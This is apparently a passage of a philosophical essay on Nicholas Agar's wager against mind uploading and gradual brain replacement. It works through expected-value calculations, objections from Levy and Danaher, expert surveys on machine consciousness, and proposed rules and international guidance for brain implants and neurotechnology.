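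Agar sees another advantage over Pascal's wager. Pascal's critics argue that there might be other gods, some of whom punish belief, whereas a person either survives uploading or doesn't. This seems too simple, because the upload might be conscious but be someone else, which would be as bad for Joan as death, or she might survive and be miserable. In a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper, the blogger Gwern warns that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. Suppose that 2 percentage points of Joan's 80% chance of survival lead to a life she would value at −20*a*. A good upload would then have to be worth about 1.8*a*, because 0.78*c* − 0.4*a* must be greater than *a*. Small chances of something much worse than death can therefore matter more than the exact chance of death.

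### What a successful upload is worth

The lottery tickets give Agar less support than he needs. Someone who prefers the chance of $1 million to the chance of $100 million must value $100 million less than 100 times as much as $1 million. But for Joan to refuse to upload at 80% confidence, she must value a successful upload less than 1.25 times as much as her biological life. Most people who would choose the $1 million ticket would probably still value $100 million more than 1.25 times as much as $1 million.

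Danaher suggests that the example may involve risk aversion, a preference for the safer bet even when the riskier one has a higher expected value. This would help Agar, but he would need a different principle of rational choice. Risk aversion might be reasonable for Joan, because she can make this bet only once and couldn't recover from losing it, whereas someone who makes hundreds of small bets can expect her wins to make up for her losses. Danaher also asks whether Agar is predicting how people will choose or saying how they should. Even if most people would be too frightened to upload, that wouldn't show that uploading was irrational.

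Agar also seems to give extra years of life more weight when he describes the loss than the gain. He thinks Joan's death would be especially bad because she could otherwise live for centuries. But an upload might live much longer. If its yearly risk of destruction were one in a million, it could expect to live a million years, so an 80% chance of success would give an expected 800,000 years, compared with her 770. It is hard to see why extra years would make her death worse but not make a successful upload better.

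Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss a possible answer. Over thousands of years, an upload might drop its memories of Joan to make room for more useful knowledge. If direct psychological connection, such as being remembered, is what matters to her, most of those years would be worth little to her now. If a chain of overlapping memories is enough, with each stage of the upload remembering the one before, all of those years would count. The same question arises, though less sharply, about a biological Joan who lives for 770 years.

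The value of refusing depends partly on what other people do. Chalmers thinks people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. If most of Joan's competitors upload and she can't earn a living, *a* falls. Agar sees little chance of a stable social agreement between uploads and people who keep their brains, because the uploads' powers would grow at an increasing rate. He uses this to argue against letting people make electronic copies of themselves while they keep their original brains. But the same problem makes refusing less safe than his table suggests, since Joan's refusal wouldn't stop anyone else from uploading.

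Agar's argument about speed is better. Signals in the brain travel at about 100 metres per second, while electronic signals can travel at 300 million. Mental processes that are much faster than conscious thought, such as those that keep us from falling over, tend to be unconscious. Agar wonders whether thinking could become too fast to be conscious. If so, the improvements that make an upload more valuable would also make it less likely to be conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upload running at normal speed has an 80% chance of being conscious and is worth 1.2*a*, while a very fast one has a 30% chance and is worth 3*a*. Their expected values are 0.96*a* and 0.9*a*, so Joan should refuse both. Combining the slow upload's chance of being conscious with the fast one's value would mislead her.

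### Levy's objections

The philosopher Neil Levy replied to Agar the same year in *Searle's Wager* (Levy, 2011). He argues that a principle of avoiding any action that might lead to death can't guide what people do, because too many actions might. He has in mind a passage in Agar's book that says the wager requires only a nonzero probability that Searle is right. Danaher gives some of Levy's examples in an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), including crossing the road, genetic enhancement, and the modest brain implants that Agar accepts. Those implants seem safe if the brain consists of fairly separate modules, but if it doesn't, even one of them might end a person's consciousness.

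For someone with 50 years left, a one-in-ten-million chance of dying on the road is an expected loss of about two and a half minutes of life. A 20% chance of dying is an expected loss of ten years, or 154 years for someone who could expect 770. Levy is right that a tiny risk isn't enough to rule something out, but this doesn't show that a 20% risk is acceptable. Danaher says he had always read Agar as objecting to risks above some threshold, or to uploading being much riskier than refusing.

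Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar recognises. According to Danaher, Levy argues in part that a person might survive the end of their consciousness, and suggests a modified version of the theory that a person is a living organism. Agar found this puzzling, and Danaher agrees, because uploading replaces the organism with something that isn't one. In any case, Joan would gain little from continuing to exist if she never experienced anything again.

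Levy's objection about value is stronger. In another article for IEET, Danaher says Levy accused Agar of switching between two points of view. Agar imagines someone who already has a greatly extended life when he considers what Joan could lose, but uses the desires of people today when he considers what she could gain. Levy compares a guaranteed £1 million with a 1% chance of £150 million. Most people would take the million, but someone who already has many millions might reasonably prefer the gamble. After a century of good health and several enhancements, Joan might likewise want things that mean nothing to her now.

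Agar had anticipated some of this. He accepted that a very rich man might look down on a mere million, but said that we can't take the same attitude to enhancement before we have been enhanced. That is a fair point about people today, but it doesn't apply to someone who has already had two hundred years of enhancements and is deciding whether to have more.

### Agar's reply

Agar answered Levy in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded that because the stakes are finite, the risk of death has to be high enough to matter, not merely non-zero.

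Agar then argued that the risk is high enough, using a principle of epistemic modesty. If people who disagree with you have the same facts and don't seem to have an ulterior motive, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Searle and many others have considered the arguments for machine consciousness and rejected them. Nobody can check from outside whether a machine is conscious. At best, the person who uploads would find out for herself, but only by taking the risk. Confidence that computers can be conscious may also depend on other disputed views. For example, Agar thinks machine consciousness is more likely if physicalism is true. He is a physicalist, but he admits he might be wrong about that too.

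In his 2011 paper, he gave a reason to expect these doubts to last. Conscious experience has puzzled philosophers for more than two thousand years. They have far better tools for examining the brain than Plato did, yet they still take ancient Greek ideas about the mind seriously. Scientists, by contrast, treat ancient Greek physics as a historical curiosity. People might become clever enough to solve the problem after uploading, but they have to decide whether to upload before then.

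Agar also imagines an omniscient being who offers you a bet on your main philosophical beliefs. You win a small amount of money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure of physicalism, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this only restates the wager in a more general form. Agar's refusal also shows very little about how confident he is. If the prize would make his life 0.1% better, he would need to be more than 99.9% sure to accept, so he should refuse even if he is 99.8% sure. At that level of confidence, Joan should upload if success would be even 1% better than staying biological.

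Epistemic modesty therefore gives Joan a reason not to treat the risk as negligible, but no way to judge whether the risk is 2% or 40%. Danaher adds that combining enough uncertain claims can make almost anything seem improbable.

On value, Agar replied that the vast intelligence Kurzweil describes might mean losing one's individuality or having values we would find alien. Levy had compared investing in uploading to learning bridge in one's early fifties in the hope of enjoying it after retirement. Agar answered that the retired bridge player will still have a recognisably human life and want company, whereas Joan would be gambling on a kind of existence that might not include her as an individual.

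Danaher sees some merit in this. He points out that uploading needn't increase intelligence so hugely, but then its advantage over a long, enhanced biological life is unclear. Joan has little reason to risk death for an upload that changes her only a little, and if it would change her enormously, she has much less idea whether she would be glad of the result. Agar's argument is most convincing here, although someone who would welcome becoming very different could still disagree.

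### How likely survival is

A survey that Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad ran in February and March 2025 offers some figures for *p*. According to *Futures with Digital Minds*, 67 experts estimated the chance that various kinds of computer system could in principle have subjective experience. For brain simulations, the median answer was 88% and the mean was 81%. The mean is close to the 80% that Agar used as an example.

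Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. The estimates also rest partly on the arguments in dispute here, since some of the experts cited gradual replacement as a reason to think that experience doesn't depend on biology. The 88% is therefore not entirely separate support for someone whom Chalmers has already persuaded.

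A more serious limitation is that the survey asked whether brain simulations could be conscious, not whether a customer would survive becoming one. Joan needs several things to be true at once. Suppose she accepts the 88% and, with invented numbers for the rest, gives these estimates:

- an 80% chance that the company's machine is of a kind that supports experience, if some machines are
- a 90% chance that the scan captures her mind accurately
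- a 60% chance that a conscious and accurate upload would be Joan and not someone else

If each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold, she can multiply them, which gives 0.88 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.38. A successful upload would have to be worth about 2.6*a* instead of 1.25*a*.

The scan might not be accurate. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* describes Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey of 312 neuroscientists. They largely agreed that memories have a physical basis but had little consensus about exactly what it is. A company that didn't know which features of the brain store memories wouldn't know what to scan.

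Philosophers are more doubtful about survival than the experts were about consciousness. In a 2020 survey, roughly 1,000 professional philosophers answered a question about someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation. Of these, 54% accepted or leaned toward the view that this is death, and just over a quarter toward the view that it is survival. These percentages aren't probabilities of death or survival, and the survey didn't separate doubts about consciousness from doubts about identity. Still, someone who takes Agar's advice about modesty should give this result some weight, and it suggests that 80% is too high for a destructive upload.

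Agar suspected that a poll of philosophers of mind would reveal some hostility to Searle's argument. In the 2020 survey, two thirds of the philosophers who answered thought that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. But someone can agree with them and still expect a detailed brain simulation to be conscious, so the result counts only slightly against Kurzweil.

### If the patient is dying

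Agar accepts that uploading can be a rational bet for someone who is terminally ill. Suppose a woman has six months to live, and a successful upload would give her 50 years, each as good as a year of her present life. Uploading is then the better bet if *p* is greater than 0.5/50, or 1%. She could be 95% sure that Searle was right and still have a good reason to upload, since a 5% chance of 50 years is worth two and a half years on average.

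The table shows how much depends on what a person gives up. It values every year equally and assumes that a successful upload lasts 1,000 years.

| Person | Years left if she refuses | Lowest chance of survival at which uploading wins |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with anti-ageing medicine | 770 | 77% |
| Healthy 30-year-old without it | 50 | 5% |
| Terminally ill | 0.5 | 0.05% |

If only the expected number of years matters, then at Agar's 80% even a healthy person with anti-ageing medicine should upload. Agar can avoid this conclusion only by denying that the additional years are worth as much to that person.

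In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar accepts that it makes sense to jump from an out-of-control car heading for a cliff, even though jumping might kill you, because staying in the car is more dangerous. He still thinks it reasonable to prefer surviving as a moderately enhanced human being if one can.

The dying patient should also compare uploading with any other treatment. Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, imagines someone with hours to live after a car crash, who must choose between an upload that controls a new body and a dangerous transplant of her own brain into a new body. If both would give her an equally good life, she should choose whichever she is more likely to survive. If she has an 80% chance of surviving the upload, the transplant is better only if more than 80% of patients survive it. If her chance is really 38%, she should prefer a transplant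 that half of patients survive.

Agar's table leaves out another option. Joan doesn't have to choose between uploading now and never uploading. She can live out her biological life and upload when she is about to die. Let *s* be the chance that she gets to the scanner in time. Waiting is then worth *a* + *spc*, because she has her biological life first and may still get the benefit of the upload, and it beats uploading immediately if

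*a* > (1 − *s*)*pc*

If Joan has a 90% chance of reaching the scanner and *p* is 80%, waiting is better than uploading now unless a successful upload is worth more than 12.5*a*, compared with 1.25*a* for never uploading. Waiting would also give scientists more time to learn whether uploads are conscious. But if anti-ageing medicine had removed most diseases, Joan would probably die suddenly in an accident, which would make her less likely to reach the scanner. If that chance, *s*, were 50%, the threshold would fall to 2.5*a*. The option of waiting still seems a better reason for a healthy person to refuse today's offer than Agar's claim that success would add little, because it applies even if a successful upload is worth 2*a*.

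### Whether anti-ageing medicine will come first

Agar's third premise is that people will be able to stop ageing before they can upload. He reasons that uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain, the part of the body that scientists understand least, and a way to convert everything relevant about it into computation.

Some evidence suggests that uploading is far off. Experts in the 2025 survey mostly expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. They gave a median chance of 15% that a brain simulation would come first, and some pointed to earlier large simulation projects that had failed to meet their goals. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't record everything a neuron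 does.

Anti-ageing medicine may be far off too. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that life expectancy for women in the longest-lived countries had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years. Escape velocity would require a rise of more than twelve months a year, at least four times as fast. Gustafsson and Kosonen report that animal research has made significant progress and may soon move to human trials. They also cite a less optimistic view, that treatments might have to begin at a very young age and so would come too late for people who are already adults.

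So Agar is probably right that stopping ageing is the easier problem, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be solved first. Some of the experts thought AI could bring brain simulations sooner. It might also speed up medicine, and nobody knows which would benefit more.

Danaher finds it hard to see why the likely order of uploading and anti-ageing treatments should matter to the person who faces the choice. By then, she will know which ones exist. If she can upload but can't stop ageing, it won't help her that people in 2011 expected the opposite. The likely order matters more to people deciding today which research to support, and Agar thinks AI researchers should avoid the more dangerous paths if uploading will be a bad bet.

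Danaher also considers a patient who could take a treatment that keeps her alive for a while, in the hope that better ones will follow. Suppose it gives her ten years and a 5% chance of living to see ageing stopped, after which she could expect 770 more. Refusing to upload is then worth about 10 + 0.05 × 770 ≈ 48 years. If a successful upload would also last 770 years, uploading is the better bet at any chance of survival above about 6%. The hope of better medicine makes refusing much more attractive than ten years alone would, but still much less attractive than it is for someone who already has that medicine. She could also live the ten years and then upload.

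### Replacing the brain in steps

Danaher applies the wager only to copying a whole brain, but Agar also means it to cover the decisive event in a gradual replacement. That event may have no sharp date, so Ruth would face the wager without a particular day on which to accept or refuse it.

Suppose she has twenty operations, and her doctors estimate a 1% risk that each one ends her experience. The total depends on what the risk comes from:

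| Source of the risk | Chance that her experience has ended after twenty operations |
|---|---|
| A separate 1% chance each time, such as a faulty batch of chips | 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% |
| One hidden fact about silicon, with a 1% chance of being unfavourable | 1% |
| One hidden fact with a 10% chance of being unfavourable, plus a separate 0.5% chance each time | 1 − 0.9 × 0.995²⁰ ≈ 19% |

In the first case, each operation carries a separate risk, so Ruth can reduce the total by having fewer of them. In the second, all twenty operations turn out well or badly together, depending on whether silicon can support experience. The last chip is as safe as the first if it can, but careful surgery won't help if it can't. The first and third totals are nearly the same, but research on silicon could remove more than half the risk in the third case and none of it in the first.

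The doctors' 1% could also be the average share of her experience that Ruth would lose in each operation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that silicon can't support experience, and that if it can't, each chip would take away a twentieth of what she experiences. Each operation would then take away 1% on average (0.2 × 1/20 = 0.01). A consent form might describe each loss as small, but after the last operation there would be a 20% chance that she experienced nothing, as in Agar's example of a single destructive upload.

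The risk might also be concentrated in some of the operations. On the biological theory Mogensen describes, the first few chips would do no harm, and experience would disappear only when too little living brain was left. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this theory is true, and that the loss is equally likely to come at any operation from the sixth to the fifteenth. Each of those ten operations then adds 2 percentage points to the risk, and the others add nothing. Ruth could learn nothing about the sixth operation from having felt fine after the first five.

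The operations can be worthwhile even if their total risk is high. If each has a separate 1% risk and makes Ruth's life 2% better, twenty of them multiply the expected value of her life by (0.99 × 1.02)²⁰, or about 1.22. But the gains are unlikely to stay the same. Her first chip restores part of her sight, while a chip that makes her slightly better at arithmetic might not improve her life by even 1%. She has to compare the benefit of each operation with the risk it adds, and she can't do that with an average for all twenty.

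She is also less free to wait than Joan. Her illness makes refusing less valuable every year, so a chance of survival that would be too low for her sister may eventually be good enough for her. But the engineers need living neurons to copy. If Ruth puts off the decisive operations until she has almost nothing to lose, the cells that hold her memories may already have died, and then even a conscious replacement would lack much of what she wanted to save.

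## Proposals to limit the replacement of brain function

Few patients could work out the risk of each chip, so Ruth might prefer a simple rule about which operations to refuse. Agar and Schneider have each suggested one. Governments have also begun to write rules for brain implants, though mostly to address dangers other than losing consciousness.

### Where Agar would stop

Agar expects people to replace what he calls peripheral parts of their minds, such as those that process visual information. He thinks they should refuse chips for the thought processes they consider essential to their conscious experience, even if the chips clearly outperform neurons. He offers this as prudential advice and doesn't propose a law. He makes an exception for the terminally ill, and he accepts that a good test of whether uploads are conscious could change the odds.

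Agar's example is awkward, because much of what a sighted person experiences is visual. He could answer that someone who stopped seeing would still be conscious. But "essential" could mean essential to having any experience at all, or to having the experiences a person values most. A painter and a mathematician might agree on what is essential to having any experience but disagree on which experiences matter most.

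Ruth couldn't tell how close she was to the limit by counting her chips. Replacing her whole cerebellum, which holds about four fifths of the brain's neurons, might affect her consciousness less than putting a few chips in the wrong part of the thalamus, where small injuries can leave people unconscious.

### Schneider's case for keeping the tissue

Schneider told Horgan that if the self depends on a working brain, people who replace too much of their brain with microchips will at some point kill themselves. She calls this "brain drain". It could happen even if the chips supported experience, because the experiences might then belong to someone else. She doesn't say how much replacement would cause it.

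She also suggested that if chips can't support consciousness, it may be "a sort of design ceiling" on how far people can enhance their intelligence. They could replace only the parts of the brain that don't produce experience, while an AI, with no experience to protect, could keep improving. This prediction assumes that chips can't support consciousness, which is unproven. Even if the prediction is right, the ceiling applies only to conscious thinking. Joan could still give hard problems to an unconscious machine, as she might use a calculator now, but she wouldn't experience solving them.

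In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) recommend that AI components "supplement the workings of intact brain tissue" rather than destroy it, even if AI could be conscious. They see no test for identity comparable to Schneider's chip test for consciousness, since an upload or a duplicate would behave like the original and believe it was the same person. Proof that silicon can be conscious would therefore be a reason to relax Agar's rule but not theirs. Philosophers would first have to rule out the view that a person is her brain, and they have argued about personal identity for centuries.

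Turner and Schneider want a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration to make companies tell customers about the dispute over identity, as drug makers must disclose medical risks. They also suggest counselling like the sessions many hospitals require before and after a genetic test, but they don't propose a ban.

A counsellor might tell Joan that biological and psychological theories disagree about whether she could survive in silicon, and that on a psychological theory a drastic change of personality might end her even if the surgeon removed nothing. If she is a soul, she needs some reason to think the soul would stay with the altered brain. If there is no lasting self, as the Buddha taught, she needn't worry about survival and can decide on other grounds, such as how much suffering the implant would prevent. Joan would understand the theories better but still not know whether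 she would survive, and many customers would probably choose a theory that supported the purchase they already wanted to make.

### Repairing the brain or adding to it

Schneider would prefer "slow, biological enhancements" for herself. Agar also relies on biology, since he expects medicine to repair ageing brains and bodies. In 2025 Viviane Tabar and colleagues reported an early repair of this kind, in which they transplanted neurons grown from stem cells into 12 people with Parkinson's disease.

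Using new living neurons avoids most of the doubts about silicon, but it doesn't guarantee that the person survives. The new neurons lack the old cells' connections, so a surgeon who replaced a whole cortex at once might produce a conscious patient who remembered nothing. This is a good reason for Schneider to specify that the replacement be slow.

Biological treatments can also be hard to undo. *Disembodied neurorights?* points out that optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, requires an irreversible genetic change to the cells.

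Another rule would allow only reversible implants that leave the original tissue working. This is a natural inference from what these writers say, though none proposes it to protect consciousness. Turner and Schneider want to keep the tissue, and Agar imagined preserving some for reinsertion, but only as part of an experiment. The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025) quotes a draft from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, that lists reversibility among the risks that policies on enhancement should address.

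A reversible chip would let Ruth switch back to her old brain tissue if scientists later found that such chips feel nothing. It wouldn't help her detect a loss of consciousness, because she would say the same things with it on or off. The old tissue would also have to stay healthy for years while the chip replaced it, and unused connections might weaken.

Removing a device can be harmful too. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reports that there is little evidence from removed devices, and that users may lose abilities they have come to depend on. In 2023 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues described a woman with epilepsy who felt that her implant, which warned her of seizures, had become part of her. When its manufacturer ran out of money, she had to have it removed against her wishes. If a person can merge with a device in this way, removing it might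 also threaten their identity.

*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) calls for a halt to all brain implants in healthy people until researchers properly understand their effects on the mind. The proposals described above would allow some of these implants.

| Rule | What it rules out | What it allows | What would relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
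| Replace only peripheral parts | Chips for thought essential to conscious experience | Chips for peripheral processing, and enhancements that leave the brain intact | A convincing test of consciousness, or a terminal illness |
| Keep intact tissue | AI parts that destroy working tissue and take over its job | Biological therapy, and AI parts that assist the brain | Good reason to think a person isn't her brain |
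| Moratorium on non-medical implants | Any implant without a medical purpose | Medical implants | A proper understanding of the effects on the mind |
| Reversible implants only (an inference) | Implants that destroy working tissue or can't safely come out | Implants that a patient can switch off and do without | Evidence that the chips preserve both experience and identity |

### Three patients

Ruth wants a chip for a damaged patch of her visual cortex. If the patch is dead, she has little to lose, and all four rules could allow the operation. At worst, she would walk around furniture and believe she could see, but have no more visual experience than before.

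Her choice is harder if the patch still partly works and the surgeon has to remove it. Suppose the patch gives her 30% of normal visual experience, and she thinks the chip has a 20% chance of giving her full visual experience and an 80% chance of giving her none. On average, the operation would reduce her visual experience from 30% to 20%, even if it let her read and cross the road again. She might reasonably accept that, but a device that stimulated the surviving cells would be better if it worked well enough.

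Anyone considering a brain implant should also ask who will maintain it. In 2022 Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that the company Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants, which more than 350 blind people had received. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), a set of recommendations led by people who have taken part in implant research, covers care after a trial ends as well as consent.

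Ruth's father, Leo, has early Alzheimer's disease, and his hippocampus is failing. Agar's rule would probably let him have an artificial one, since Henry Molaison remained conscious after losing most of his. But if memory is what makes Leo the same person over time, his survival depends heavily on his hippocampus, even if his consciousness does not.

The experimental devices that Theodore Berger and his colleagues have tested work with a living hippocampus, so they fit Turner and Schneider's advice. But as the disease destroyed more of Leo's tissue, a device like this might have to take over more of the hippocampus's function. It could go from assisting the hippocampus to replacing it without another operation, and the rule about intact tissue wouldn't set a stopping point.

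Leo could first try a device outside his head. Turner and Schneider discuss SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck that takes pictures throughout the day, and think such records could strengthen a person's connection to their past. But some philosophers hold that people become who they are partly by telling the story of their own lives. If software arranged Leo's pictures, the story might no longer be his own.

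Waiting for better evidence would harm Leo more than the others. He would lose memories every month, and he might lose the ability to give consent. Under the UNESCO draft, a representative would then decide in his best interest, possibly about an implant he had never discussed.

Joan is healthy and wants to reason faster. If the implant replaced part of her frontal cortex, Agar, Turner and Schneider would presumably tell her to refuse it. If it only assisted her brain, they could accept it, but the moratorium would still forbid it. For now, she would lose very little by refusing. Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, which found that no commercial brain-computer interface had shown robust improvement beyond normal human ability in real conditions.

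In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Gordon and Seth (2024) look for a middle way between unrestricted development and a ban on non-medical uses. They expect treatment and enhancement to be very hard to separate in practice. An implant that lets Joan think as fast at 70 as she did at 30 could be either. This is a serious problem for the moratorium, but a smaller one for Agar's rule and Turner and Schneider's, which depend on what happens to her brain tissue and not on why she wants the device.

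Even an added implant could change Joan without her noticing. Gordon and Seth warn that people may not feel gradual changes in themselves, and that a device could make them want further changes. Joan might buy a second upgrade because the first had made her want it.

### No agreed map

Agar's rule requires a surgeon to know which parts of the brain are essential, but Gordon and Seth note that mental processes are hard to tie to a single region. Remembering a face, for instance, involves far more than the hippocampus. Theories of consciousness also differ over which regions matter, with some emphasising the back of the cortex and others the front.

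A cautious surgeon could treat a region as essential to consciousness if any serious theory does. This would still leave for replacement some regions that most theories count as peripheral, including the retina, the inner ear and probably the cerebellum. Patients who lack a region can provide further evidence of whether consciousness depends on it. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman who was born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but she was plainly conscious.

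The cautious rule would prohibit replacing most of the cortex, including the area that Ruth wants repaired. The rule makes sense for Joan, who can do without her implant. For Ruth, the surgeon would have to weigh a possible loss of experience against her existing blindness.

### What the neurotechnology rules cover

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which isn't legally binding. It calls on states to prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use enhancement, and any enhancement that undermines "human dignity, identity or equal opportunity", according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. In a 2026 brochure, three of UNESCO's national commissions add that nobody should use neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy children, and that workers must be able to opt out at any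 time.

Neither summary explains what undermining someone's identity means, though a government could read the words about identity as a ban on chips that end the existence of the person who buys them. Neither mentions that a device might end consciousness, and the brochure refers to a person's "level of consciousness" only as something that data might reveal.

UNESCO gives more attention to agency. In its draft, it said that nobody should use neurotechnology to manipulate people, and asked states to prohibit devices from using neural data to change people's behaviour in real time without their consent. This prohibition would cover an AI implant that secretly made someone want to apologise to her sister.

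Other recent rules and proposals also deal mainly with what companies, researchers and governments might do to people:

- **Coercion.** Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes a non-binding report that covers lie detection and attempts to read or alter the minds of suspects and prisoners.
- **Medical research.** According to *Consent in flux*, China issued ethics guidelines in 2024, 2025 and 2026 that cover autonomy, privacy, risks and benefits, and how committees should review trials of brain-computer interfaces.
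- **Brain data.** LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, describes an October 2026 paper on protecting and sharing it. In the United States, Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that collect or share it unfairly.

Some scholars want a human right to mental integrity. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* describes it as protection against unsolicited interference with people's minds. Joan would ask for her implant, so this right presumably wouldn't stop a company from selling it to her.

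It may be too early for a law about losing consciousness through brain replacement. *Neurorights*, which examines proposals for Brazil, warns against treating science-fiction scenarios as immediate reasons to legislate. No company can yet replace working cortex with a chip. Lawmakers could still require special approval for any device that does so. This requirement would not affect today's patients, and it would be in place before the first such device is sold.

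### The right to take the risk

Joan might say that it is her brain and her decision. In a 2019 Edge essay, *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider wrote that the future of the mind should be both a cultural and an individual decision, not one for AI companies to make. She compared the companies' own ethics boards to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Requiring disclosure and counselling, as she and Turner suggest, would leave the choice with Joan.

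Schneider insists that enhancement must be truly optional, but Joan's choice to get implants could add to the pressure on her colleagues to do the same. A ban on indirect pressure would be hard to enforce if the pressure came only from colleagues who worked faster.

Consent also can't fully protect Joan. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. Agreeing to an implant that made Joan a passenger would be similar. If the implant ended her consciousness instead, nobody would be left to use her right to withdraw.

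Joan could decide before the operation what evidence should make her doctors switch the implant off, whatever she said afterwards. This would protect her if the evidence correctly showed that she had lost consciousness, but if she was still conscious, the doctors would be overruling her pleas to leave her alone.
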